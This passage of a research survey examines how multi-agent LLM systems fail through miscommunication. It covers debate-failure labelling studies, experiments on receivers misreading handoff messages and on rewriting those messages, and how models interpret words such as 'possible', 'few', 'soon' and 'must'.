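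Studying only failures can't show which errors cause them and which are common in successful runs too. Pitre and colleagues therefore sampled 500 multi-round debates that ended correctly and had a model list the errors in each, with the outcome withheld. It listed at least one error in 91.2% of them.

The researchers compared successful debates with failed ones from the same six datasets. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both groups, and errors with tools or evidence in 39% of successes and 38% of failures. But agents kept to a wrong framing of the question after a correction in 8% of successes and 60% of failures, and they agreed prematurely in 20% of successes and 71% of failures. Pitre and colleagues conclude that debates succeed when the agents recover from their mistakes, since nearly all agents make some.

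However, the model had different instructions for the two groups. The instructions for failed debates told it that the group had got the answer wrong and required at least three labels. Those for successful debates let it return an empty list. A model told that a group agreed on a wrong answer will readily label the agreement premature. The instructions also affected what counted as a communication error, a label that was more common in successes (34.6%) than in failures (18.4%). Pitre and colleagues attribute this to minor complaints that only the instructions for successful debates brought out, and say that they interpret only large gaps.

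Another of their results casts doubt on one of the large gaps. To train a warning system, they had a newer model label 304 debates without seeing the outcomes. The debates came in pairs on the same question, one ending correctly and the other wrongly. The model found premature consensus in 134 debates, split almost evenly between correct and wrong ones. So the gap between 20% and 71% may be due in good part to hindsight, or to hard questions that produce both hasty agreement and wrong answers. The definitions also differed slightly between the two labeling exercises, so it is difficult to say how much of the gap would remain in a fair test.

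### Team size, roles and mixed models

Pitre and colleagues investigated what drives failures by giving the same questions to set-ups that differed in only one respect. Access to evidence mattered most. When agents could retrieve supporting text for questions that combine several facts, the failure rate fell from 74.6% to 36.4%.

Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often overruled a correct minority, which happened in 11.4% of debates with three agents and 17.7% with seven. A correct minority prevailed over a wrong majority in 7.9% of debates with three agents and 2.5% with seven. Groups with a supervisor switched back and forth between answers less often but did not fail less often overall.

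Assigned roles, such as sceptic or verifier, had no detectable effect. The role set-up also let the agent assigned to read evidence see supporting passages, which probably explains most of one three-model team's gain from 39% without roles to 71% with them on HotpotQA, a test of questions that need several facts.

It is still unclear whether agents misunderstand each other more in teams that mix models than in teams built on a single model. In their main text, Pitre and colleagues report that single-model teams had fewer communication failures but more recovery failures, and suggest that identical models coordinate easily but share blind spots. However, the two kinds of team worked on different sets of questions, and the appendix states that Pitre and colleagues "do not compare them", so the reported difference should carry no weight.

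### Why the percentages can't be compared

MAST's 9.55% for communication, the 14.2% from Pitre and colleagues and the unquantified failure modes in A²-Failures have almost nothing in common, although they look like three measurements of the same thing.

| Taxonomy | Runs | Setting | Models | Labeller | What a percentage means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | 1,642, failed and successful | One team, one user | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others of their time | OpenAI's o1, checked against experts | Share of all labels |
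| A²-Failures | Over 2,500 | Separate principals, private files | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and others | Analysis agents, with human checks | No rates given |
| Pitre and colleagues | 3,211 failed debates | Everyone answers the same question | Open-weight models | GPT-5.4-nano, checked against people on 200 debates | Share of failed debates |

The choice of denominator can change a figure several times over. In the data of Pitre and colleagues, communication problems occur in 14.2% of failed debates but make up 3.2% of labels, because the average failed debate carries almost five labels. *AgentAsk* (2025) sorted 824 annotated cases into four kinds of handoff error: missing content (29.1%), unclear references (27.3%), corrupted intermediate results (36.8%) and a mismatch with the receiver's role (6.8%). These add up to 100%, so every case counts as a handoff error, and the 29.1% for missing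 content isn't comparable with MAST's 0.85% for withheld information.

Studies also draw the boundaries between categories differently. *CooperBench* (2026), a study of coding agents, includes among coordination failures cases where agents told each other their plans and then did not follow them. *MAADBench* (2026) has a fixed rule that any failure after an earlier one on the same puzzle counts as "error propagation". One misread message that ruined five later steps would therefore add five to the error propagation count and at most one to any other.

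Some failures can occur only in certain settings. According to Shekkizhar and colleagues, step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. Those three modes make up 20.7% of MAST's labels. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) searched 600 of MAST's public traces for faults that occur when several agents change shared data at once. It found none, because the traces record conversations and tool calls but not shared data.

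The mix of failures a study finds depends on where its cases come from, even when the definitions stay the same. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* applied the same 65 failure types to 1,196 failures reported on GitHub, where developers publish code and log faults, and to 397 described in research papers. External tools and interfaces caused 26.3% of the GitHub failures and 2.8% of those in papers, while planning failures made up 0.7% and 8.1%. Researchers write about failures that interest them, which may not be the ones that most often break developers' software.

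Failure labels also vary with the person or model applying them. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts separately marked the steps that caused trouble in 289 runs, and differed in up to about 60% of cases. Often both judgments were reasonable. For example, one expert expected the agents to search the web first, and another thought it fine to start with code. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators worked independently before a fourth settled the labels. All three had fully agreed with the final label in only 35% of 536 cases, and in 19% none of them had. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that models used as judges often agreed on whether a run had succeeded but disagreed on the type of failure, although they had the same inputs and definitions.

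A fair comparison would need the same annotators to label the same runs under both schemes. The closest attempts did not do this. *Ask Your Advisor* applied MAST's definitions to more than 1,600 new failed runs, but its main analysis picks one primary failure for each run, whereas MAST's counts include every failure found. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) labelled existing traces under a new scheme, with a single model as annotator. It covered only eight runs from the MAST data, one of which turned out to have ended with the correct answer.

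## Do different models read the same message as the same task?

Annotators of failed runs see what an agent did but have to guess how it interpreted a message. Yang and colleagues measured this interpretation directly by sending the same messages to five models and asking each one which task it had been given.

They call the quantity they wanted to estimate prospective interpretation risk. It is the probability that a particular receiver, given a particular message, reconstructs a task other than the one the sender intended. In symbols,

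risk(*m*, *R*) = P(*Z* is not in *Z*\* | *m*, *z*\*, *x*, *R*)

where *m* is the message, *R* the receiver, *z*\* the intended task, *x* the information the sender can see, and *Z* the task the receiver reconstructs. *Z*\* is the set of all tasks equivalent to *z*\*. A receiver here is a model plus its configuration, and the same model with other instructions counts as a different receiver. The risk is "prospective" because a sender would like to know it before sending.

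Risk in this sense differs from ambiguity because it depends on the receiver. A sentence with several readings carries little risk if the receiver always picks the intended one, but a sentence that looks clear can be risky if the receiver tends to misread it.

### The probe

Nobody can observe the task a model has reconstructed, so Yang and colleagues used a multiple-choice question. Their messages were factual questions from six public question sets, written in one fixed template. For each message, another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, described the intended task in new words, along with a similar but different task as a decoy. If the answer was a particular person or thing, the decoy task was to give its category. A question about an Italian fashion designer, for example, could mean "give the designer's name" or "say what kind of thing this is". If the answer was itself a category, the two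 tasks contrasted a value with an attribute.

The receiver saw the message and three options: the intended task, the decoy and "none of these". In each of six separate calls, it had to choose the option that best matched the message. The wording and the order of the options changed each time. The receiver's misreading rate is the share of wrong choices, including "none of these".

In a separate call, the same receiver answered the question without seeing the options, so they could not give it a hint about the task. Software checked whether the response contained an accepted answer.

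The test gave each of 6,629 messages to five open-weight models from different developers, for a total of 33,145 message-receiver pairs. All the models ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their output, and five repeats of the whole test gave nearly identical rates.

### How far apart the receivers were

Across all pairs, receivers misread messages 4.4% of the time. Rates for individual models ranged from 1.7% to 10.7%, and within each question set the worst receiver misread 4 to 13 times as often as the best.

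| Receiver | All probes | Intended task listed first or second | Intended task listed last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 1.7% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.3% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 5.2% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Nemotron-3 Nano 30B | 10.7% | 3.8% | 24.5% |

The last column shows that much of Nemotron's 10.7% has nothing to do with the messages. Nemotron tended to avoid whichever option came last under all six wordings of the probe, and it got about a quarter of the probes wrong when the right answer was last. This is a multiple-choice habit, and a worker agent that gets an ordinary handoff never sees a list of options. A calculation from the published rates puts Nemotron's excess at nearly a third of all the misreadings in the study.

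The models still differ when only probes with the right answer in first or second place are counted. Mistral then becomes the worst receiver at 5.5%, nearly four times Qwen's rate, and the gap within single question sets ranges from 1.7-fold to 14-fold. The 4-to-13-fold range in the study's summary does not include this correction.

The ranking also changes with the material. On the full set of probes, Mistral was the second-worst receiver overall but the best on Mintaka, one of the six question sets, and gpt-oss was the best on another, so a developer can't rely on a single reading score per model for all material.

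### Why checking answers hides misreading

Most tests of agents measure only the final result. The next table sorts the 33,145 pairs by whether the reading was correct and whether the answer was right. Yang and colleagues published the figures for "misread, right answer" and "read correctly, wrong answer", and the other two follow from the totals.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
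| Read the task correctly | 39.2% | 56.4% | 95.6% |
| Misread the task | 1.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% |

An evaluator who sees only the answers would count the 1.4% as successes, though they make up 32% of all misreadings. On FreebaseQA, the easiest of the sets, 72% of misreadings came with an answer that passed. Wrong answers are just as poor a sign of misreading, since about 95% of them came from receivers that had read the task correctly. The models had no search tool and often didn't know the fact, so rewording the message would rarely address the cause of these failures.

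The 32% may be too high, though, because the probe and the answer came from separate runs. A receiver could get the multiple-choice question wrong and still understand the message when it answered. Nemotron's trouble with the last option would produce this pattern. The answer check was also lenient, since it accepted any response that contained the right name, regardless of the rest. It is safer to conclude that the answers are weak evidence of whether a receiver understood the message. On five of the six question sets, receivers that had misread the message failed the answer check at a rate within five percentage points of receivers that had not.

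### Repairing the message before sending it

To repair messages in advance, a sender needs a way to identify the risky ones. Asking a capable model to judge whether a message is ambiguous barely helped. Given one misread message and one correctly read message, the judge ranked the misread one as riskier 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A small predictor trained on the receivers' past mistakes did so 73% of the time. It was almost as accurate without information about which model would receive the message, so the risky messages were largely the same for every receiver. The receiver's identity mainly added information about that model's overall rate of misreading.

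Yang and colleagues then tried rewriting the risky messages. From 4,255 trial rewrites of 600 training questions, they learned how much each of eight wording features affected misreading, including a long question, a pronoun, and a failure to state the expected output. For each new message, they gave DeepSeek V4 Flash up to three harmful features to remove and had it write four candidates. A second call rejected any candidate that changed the task. They then used the risk model to choose one of the rest, or kept the original if the model rated none of them better. They tested this method on 1,579 questions not used for training.

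| Message sent | Misread | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.16% | 59.33% |
| Rewritten with a general request for clarity | 3.85% | 58.15% |
| Rewritten with guidance on risky features | 2.31% | 58.33% |
| As above, with the receiver's identity known | 2.30% | 58.58% |

Guided rewriting cut misreading by 44%. In 97% of cases, it kept the question and just added a line stating the expected output, such as "Give the name of the Italian fashion designer." General rewriting still left the output unstated in 95% of cases, and it slightly raised misreading in three of the five receivers. An unstated output was the most harmful feature for every model. The added line lowered misreading for all five, by about 5 points for Nemotron and 2.6 for Mistral, but by 0.7 or less for the others.

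Wording could still cause errors that depended on the receiver. In an earlier version of the method, the rewriter copied words like "kind" and "attribute" from the task description into some messages. gpt-oss took them literally and chose the decoy. On the value-versus-attribute questions, its misreading rate was 2.65 points higher than with the original messages.

One reason to discount the 44% is that the new line states the output, and the probe asks which output the sender wants, so the rewrite nearly supplies the answer. A better understanding of the task should also have improved the receivers' answers, but wrong answers fell by only one point, and the general rewrites did just as well on that count. However, most failures here came from missing knowledge, which a better reading could do little to fix. Rewriting a handoff might help more when the receiver can do the work it asks for,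 but the study did not test this.

The repair takes only one sentence, so a sender loses little by adopting it anyway. The retailer's planner could add "Report how many records you moved to cheaper storage, and delete none." The worker would then have a description of the finished job, but still no information about the legal hold.

### When it helps to know who is reading

A sender might hope to do better by tailoring each message to its receiver. Yang and colleagues prove a condition for when this is worth anything. Take the expected loss from the one message that is best on average, and subtract the expected loss when the sender can choose the best message for each receiver:

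gain = min over messages of E[loss] − E[min over messages of loss]

The gain is never negative, and it is zero exactly when a single message is best for every receiver. Large differences between receivers don't guarantee any gain. With invented misreading rates and two equally likely receivers:

| | Receiver A | Receiver B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Message 2 | 5% | 1% | 3% |
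| Message 3 | 4% | 8% | 6% |

A sender choosing between messages 1 and 2 should send message 2 whichever receiver is reading, even though receiver A misreads it five times as often as B. A sender choosing between messages 1 and 3 should send message 3 to A and message 1 to B, which lowers the average misreading rate from 6% to 3%.

The rewriting experiment was of the first type. When the researchers removed the system's estimate of the receiver's identity, only 2 of 7,895 message choices changed.

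The researchers also tested when a sender should check which of the five models it was dealing with. The sender could give the receiver one of 192 stored test tasks and see whether the receiver solved it, which is different from asking a clarifying question about the message. Before giving a task, the sender worked out how each possible result would change its beliefs about which model the receiver was, and whether it would then send a different message. It gave the task only if the expected drop in misreading outweighed a small penalty for testing. The researchers call this expected drop the value of interpretation information.

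The sender asked in 18.2% of cases, and misreading fell from 3.84% to 3.79%, or roughly one misreading avoided for every 400 queries. The starting figure is lower than in the rewriting experiment because the sender was already choosing among rewrites by predicted risk, and the questions were different. Even perfect knowledge of the receiver would have lowered misreading only to 3.77%. Asking every time raised correct identification of the receiver from 25% to 44%, but misreading was still 3.80% because one message was best for all five models in half the questions. In a replication with new questions, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Asking did not make receivers give the right answer more often in either group.

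The experiment supports the rule about when to ask, but the test material left almost nothing to ask about. The test was narrow, covering only five open-weight models and short factual questions with one decoy each. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that handoffs between agents are longer, carry earlier results and leave more room for different readings.

Other experiments have found that the best message does depend on the receiver in some cases. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tuned a prompt for each of several models, then gave it unchanged to the others on the same 559 chess puzzles. The prompt tuned for a model called Jev 1.13 improved all seven other models. The prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but made five of the other seven worse. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the worked examples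 in a prompt down to the minimum that one model needed. One such prompt, made for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, failed on all five of the other models. A larger Qwen model met the required constraints 95.4% of the time on average with prompts cut down for other models. Two agents that settle on very terse messages because they suit one model may therefore have trouble when a developer swaps in another.

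The size of the effect depends on the task. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved tuned prompts between models on a test of whether one text follows from another. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average, and the receiving model gave the same answer with and without the prompt in 90.4% of cases. None of these three studies used a probe, so their results don't show whether a chess prompt fails because the receiver misreads it or because it understands the advice but can't use it.

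### What developers of the models say

Model developers now publish separate prompting guides for different versions, and the guides describe differences in how the models interpret instructions. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, that model takes prompts literally and does not extend an instruction from one item to the next or infer requests that the user didn't make. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Opus 4.7* likewise calls that model more literal than its predecessors. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* says that model is better at inferring the user's underlying goal from context, so developers often needn't spell out every step. If the retailer's planner wrote "leave the held accounts out of the January file" and expected the worker to do the same for February, the guides suggest that a worker running GPT-5.6 might do so, but one running Opus 4.8 might not.

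Models can interpret even a request to act differently. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that "can you suggest some changes" will sometimes get suggestions when the user wanted the changes made. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* notes that when the user's intent is unclear, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for approval.

Anthropic gives an example of how a more faithful reading can look like a loss of ability. A developer's program asks a model to review code and "only report high-severity issues". After switching to Opus 4.8, the developer may see fewer real bugs reported. Earlier models applied the instruction more loosely, and the new model may have found just as many bugs but left out the minor ones, as the prompt told it to. Anthropic recommends a concrete threshold instead of a word like "important".

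These are the makers' own descriptions and include no misreading rates, but they are useful evidence that the same message can have a different effect when only an agent's model version changes.

### Differences that come from the text

Some disagreement between models comes from the message itself. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared the labels that 13 models and human coders gave to the same texts. In the studies with more reliable human coders, the models' rate of agreement with a further human coder was about 0.89 on texts that two people had labelled the same way and 0.66 on texts they had labelled differently. The models also disagreed with each other much more on the texts that people had labelled differently, where a different reading isn't necessarily a mistake.

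Models also interpret written rules differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three leading models judged whether responses complied with OpenAI's published behaviour specification for its models. They agreed only moderately, and their disagreements stemmed from different interpretations of the principles and wording. The study also found direct conflicts between principles in the specification, which even a careful reader cannot resolve from the text alone.

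When text is this open to interpretation, even the same model may decide differently from one run to the next. *DRIP-R* (2026) gave four models cases to decide under ambiguous retail policies, and all four reached the same decision in only 4.2% of them. In three runs of each model on 98 of the cases, GPT-4.1 agreed with itself 69.5% of the time and GPT-5 only 34.2%. For three of the four models, a second run was nearly as unpredictable as a switch to another model. Knowing which model will receive a message would therefore help the sender little, and it would do better to clarify the policy in the message. The experiments of Yang and colleagues could hardly show this instability, because they ran their receivers at temperature 0.

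It is unclear whether models from the same provider read messages more alike than models from different providers. Three of the four models in *DRIP-R* came from OpenAI, and they agreed with each other in 21.1% of cases. But *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) found that when models labelled utterances with a written codebook, labels varied far more between providers than between models from one provider. The tasks differ, and *DRIP-R* had too few models to compare providers properly. In the labelling study, telling one model to imitate different experts produced little variation, so a developer who wants a second reading of a message would probably learn more by using another provider's model than by giving the same model a new persona.

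Training may also make it harder for a model to recognize an ambiguity it has to resolve. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) had models translate ambiguous Chinese sentences many times. After pretraining alone, the models' translations covered several readings. After instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions, most of the models strongly favored one. An agent built on such a model may act on its preferred reading every time, which would make it look certain.

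Ambiguity explains much less of the difference between models' results when the message is a detailed specification. *Doc2CI* (2026) had several models turn written descriptions into configuration files for software that builds and tests code automatically. It then examined the widest gaps, where one model scored near the top and another near zero on the same description. The description allowed several correct files in only 1.2% of these cases. In 20.9%, the low-scoring model's output was broken, for example an essay instead of a configuration file. For messages like these, a sender that wants better results should check the receiver's ability, or the scoring, before changing the wording.

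## What do "likely", "possible" and "soon" mean to different models?

The retailer's planner wrote that the old customer records were "probably" no longer needed. "Probably" is a verbal probability expression, a word or phrase that describes how likely something is without giving a number. Psychologists and intelligence analysts began to measure how people read such expressions decades before anyone did the same with language models.

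### What people mean by them

In the best-known case, which comes from the CIA, a 1951 intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent (1964) recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds this meant. Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the wording, said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, whose figures ranged from 20% to 80%. They had worked on the text together without noticing that they disagreed, because each of them could accept the same phrase.

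Averages over many people are much steadier. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected 20 studies of 52 expressions, whose participants included students, physicians and science writers. For most expressions, the average figure varied only modestly between studies. Mosteller and Youtz also found that "very" roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70%, "very likely" should mean about 85%.

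"Possible" was an exception, because some people put it near zero, meaning that something can't be ruled out, and others put it near 50%.

The probability a word conveys also depends on context. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that people take the same expression to mean a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare. They also read "possible" as more likely when it refers to deafness than to insomnia, even if both conditions are equally common.

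### Early tests on models

Until recently, language models were poor at matching words like "likely" to probabilities. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) tested models on short scenes, each followed by a conclusion whose probability people had rated. One version of the conclusion used an expression that fitted the rating, and the other used one at least 40 points off. GPT-2 preferred the right version 45.6% of the time, and two versions of RoBERTa, another model of that period, did so about 54% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, and people reached 89.5%. Further training on such examples raised RoBERTa to 84.4%.

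By 2024, models interpreted these words roughly as people do. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared the probabilities that models and 123 people assigned to 17 expressions. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 expressions and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4 matched people on "almost certain" and "about even", but its median for "likely" differed from theirs by 15 percentage points.

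Tang and colleagues found that the probabilities models gave for some expressions depended on the language of the prompt. GPT-3.5's median for "we doubt" differed by 65 points between English and Chinese. Translation may explain this, since the usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect". When asked in Chinese, ERNIE-4, a model trained mostly on Chinese text, gave different probabilities from GPT-3.5 for several expressions.

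### Nineteen models and eleven expressions

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, ran a larger and more current test on 19 models, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to small open-weight models such as Mistral 7B. They asked each model ten times for a single number between 0 and 100 for each of eleven expressions, ranging from "impossible" through "unlikely", "possible" and "likely" to "certain". They then compared the results with Mosteller and Youtz's averages. The prompt defined both ends of the scale because some models had reversed it in earlier trials.

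The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do. They also agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most from people on "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37. The models disagreed with each other more on this word than on any other.

That 14-point gap depends on which human average you use. Ulmer and colleagues give 42% for "possible", with answers from 17% to 89%, and a table another group compiled from several studies gives 46.4%. An average also describes people poorly when they split into two groups, and few of them may mean anything close to 37%. The models' reading seems to match that of the higher group.

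The models also put most other expressions a little higher than people did. For "likely" and "unlikely", the difference was about 5 points on average. This does no harm between two agents that share the shift. It matters more when a person reads an agent's report, because "side effects are unlikely" will suggest a smaller risk to the person than the model meant.

In the study by Petridis and colleagues, models rated both positive and negative expressions higher than people did, and this result is solid. The abstract reports "a systematic upward bias" specifically for negative expressions such as "unlikely" and "improbable", but the evidence for an extra rise in their ratings is weaker. That rise was about 2 points. It was borderline significant in one test, just short of significance in another, and not significant when the models also had to explain their answers. Petridis and colleagues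 call it suggestive.

### Explanations steady each model but not the group

In another condition, the models had to write a few sentences of reasoning along with their number. This made most models more consistent from one try to the next, but the models' answers moved further apart from each other. Qwen 14B and Llama 3 8B, for example, moved further from the human figures for "possible" and "probable". The wider spread is shown in charts of each model's answers, with no summary figure, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Still, a developer shouldn't expect two agents to agree on what a word means just because each has reasoned about it.

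Some models became less consistent when they had to explain their answers. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 gave nearly the same answer every time for most expressions, but their figures for "possible" varied much more once explanations were required. Petridis and colleagues suggest that the explanations brought out the two readings that divide people. Other cases were mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano once put "impossible" at 90% because it reversed the scale. The open model gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" a 1 because it estimated how often the exact text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing.

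### From number to word and back

Agents have to write these expressions as well as read them, so Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model interprets an expression consistently with how it used it. They gave the model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase that fits it. In a separate call, they gave the model its own answer and asked for a number. The round-trip error is the distance between the two numbers, averaged over 150 trips.

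A model that always answers 50, whatever its input, has an average error of 25, so a model with a higher error does worse than one that uses no information. A model that only ever returns *k* different numbers has an average error of at least 25/*k*.

| Model | Different numbers returned | Lowest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
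| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

The large models lose only a few points in the exchange. The smallest models do worse than if they had always given the same answer, although only Mistral's results were indistinguishable from random pairing. This matters for multi-agent systems because developers often choose small, cheap models as workers.

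In the test, each model read only words it had written itself, so two models could both score perfectly and still attach different numbers to "possible". A more direct test for agents would have one model write the word and another read it.

### Does "very likely" mean 35%?

A table in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict all of this. It lists GPT-4o's probability as 0.355 for "very likely" and 0.000 for "likely", against 0.853 and 0.655 for people. If GPT-4o understood the words that way, a handoff containing either would be dangerous.

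The figures reflect how often a model's answers were right when it used each expression. Duan and colleagues had models answer questions from standard tests and attach uncertainty expressions to their answers. They then fitted a score to each expression so that the scores would predict, as well as possible, which answers were right. The table's scores for GPT-4o come from SciQ, a set of science questions. A low score for "very likely" therefore means that GPT-4o's answers with this phrase were right less often than its answers with, say, "confident". It doesn't show what GPT-4o takes the phrase to mean, because the model wasn't asked.

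The scores are hard to interpret even as a measure of accuracy. Taken literally, GPT-4o's score of 0.000 for "likely" would mean that every answer it marked "likely" was wrong, which is hard to believe. All the published scores for GPT-4o are multiples of 1/31, from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests that they are ranks or rescaled values rather than probabilities. The method also pulls the scores of similarly spelled phrases towards each other.

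The two studies don't conflict, because a model can read "very likely" as about 85% and still attach it to answers that are right much less often. Duan and colleagues found that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the human meanings of GPT-4o's expressions of uncertainty predicted its mistakes worse than chance. An agent that reads another's hedge correctly may therefore still learn little about whether the claim is true.

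### When the reader has an opinion of its own

The test of 19 models used the words on their own, but in a message they describe a claim that the receiver may already believe or disbelieve. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested whether this changes how the words are read. They gave people and ten models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thinks it is. Nobody can check a claim about Maria's boss, so the answer has to be based on the word "likely". Seven of the ten models matched the most common human readings better than the average person did.

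They then used general-knowledge claims, half of them true and half false. The question was still what the speaker believed, so the truth of the claim shouldn't have mattered. But the six best models gave figures 7 points higher on average when the claim was true. For "possible", the difference reached 49.5 points. People's readings shifted far less. The pattern held on 400 more science statements, with gaps of 6 to 17 points for all models but one.

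"Possible" is probably the word most affected by a model's own beliefs, because it is so vague that those beliefs can determine the probability the model assigns to it. The average of 51 for the word on its own may therefore be a poor guide to how a model reads it in a real message. For example, a worker that thinks the legal hold is irrelevant could read "legal thinks it possible that the hold covers these accounts" as a remote chance, while a worker that thinks the hold is relevant could read it as near-certainty.

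Belem and colleagues found that models mistakenly attribute their own judgement of a claim to Maria, when they could reasonably just conclude that she is wrong. This mistake also affects what models write. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for a headline about scientists who thought it "probable" that humans drive climate change, it wrote that scientists "conclude" this. When the claim was about vaccines and autism, it changed "probable" to "possible". The model's belief was correct here, but an agent that relays another's findings in this way changes how strongly the other agent stated them, and the hedge may disappear altogether as later agents pass the findings on.

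These were 2024 models, and the newer test deliberately left out claims, so the size of the effect in current models is unclear.

### When a misread word changes a decision

A misreading of 14 points matters only if it changes what the receiver does. Suppose the retailer's manager writes to the worker, "It is possible that some of these records are under legal hold", and means 37%, but the worker takes it to mean 51%. The worker can move the records at once or first pay $4,500 for a legal check. Moving held records would cost the company $10,000. (Apart from the two readings, the figures are invented.) The check is worth paying for if the chance of a hold is above 4,500/10,000, or 45%, so the worker would pay for it at 51% but not at 37%.

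| | Chance of a hold | Expected cost of moving at once | Cost of checking first | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the manager means | 37% | $3,700 | $4,500 | Move at once |
| What the worker reads | 51% | $5,100 | $4,500 | Check first |

If the manager means 37% and the worker reads 51%, the worker orders a check that the manager would have skipped. If 37% is right, ordering the check costs $800 more on average than skipping it. If the manager instead means 51%, correctly, and the worker reads 37%, the worker skips a check it should have made, which costs an extra $600 on average.

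More generally, let *p* be the chance the sender means, *r* the chance the receiver reads, *t* the threshold for acting, and *L* the loss at stake. The misreading changes the decision only if *t* lies between *p* and *r*. The extra expected cost is then

*L* × |*p* − *t*|

which can't exceed *L* × |*p* − *r*|, or $1,400 in this case. If thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a gap of 14 points would change 14% of decisions.

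The harm depends on where the threshold lies. If moving held records cost $100,000, the check would be worthwhile above 4.5%, and the worker would order it on either reading. The gap may be much wider than 14 points. A manager who uses "possible" for anything above zero might mean 5%, and then the worker would make the wrong decision at any threshold between 5% and 51%. Belem and colleagues also found that a model's readings vary less than those of a group of people. A company that sends the same sentence to a hundred copies of one worker would therefore tend to get the same mistake from all of them, while a hundred employees would interpret the sentence in more varied ways.

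### "A few", "soon" and "urgent"

Words for quantity have the same problem. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a CIA survey from Kent's time, lists "few" and "several" alongside the probability words as terms that intelligence reports use imprecisely. *VAQUUM* (2025) points out that "a few people were at the party" draws attention to those who came, while "few people were at the party" draws attention to those who stayed away. A worker's report that "few records failed" would therefore reassure the planner, while "a few records failed" might prompt it to ask about the failures.

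There is little evidence on how models interpret these words. In *From Word Models to World Models* (2023), a language model that translated sentences into code turned "only a few" into "at most 3". When the researchers repeatedly sampled its translations of "most", they got several meanings. According to *VAQUUM*, most tests of models that take images as input have covered exact quantifiers rather than vague ones.

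The closest evidence on "soon" is about how people use words for past time. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) models native speakers' judgments of when "recently", "just" and "a long time ago" fit an event. The model needed to account for the kind of event as well as the word, since what counts as recent differs from one kind to another. "Soon" presumably works the same way, so a receiver has to know how long a job normally takes and what is waiting for it. The worker that was told to "archive the old customer records soon" didn't know about the monthly bill, which alone set the deadline.

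"Urgent" is harder still, because it can mean that a matter is serious or that there is little time to deal with it. Models split between these two readings in Yang and colleagues' hospital triage example. Evidence on models is thin here too, but the sender can avoid the ambiguity by writing "before 18:00 on 31 October" instead of "soon". Giving the reason for the deadline also helps the worker decide what to do if it can't be met.

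### "Should" and "must"

Researchers have studied words of obligation more. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) gave models sentences with "must" or "have to", then the same sentences with weaker words such as "recommend" or "suggest", and asked whether the act was an obligation. The models said yes significantly less often with the weaker words, even when the duty was genuine. A sender who softens an instruction out of politeness therefore risks the receiver treating it as optional. "I'd suggest leaving out the 300 held customers" may get a different result from "you must leave out the 300 held customers", although the law requires the same of the worker either way.

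Models also write "should" and "have to" less than people do, and "must" and "need to" as much or more, according to *The Deontic Gap* (2026). The study covered how models write these words, not how they interpret them, but an agent that rewrites a person's instructions for a worker agent might make them more or less binding if it uses its usual wording.

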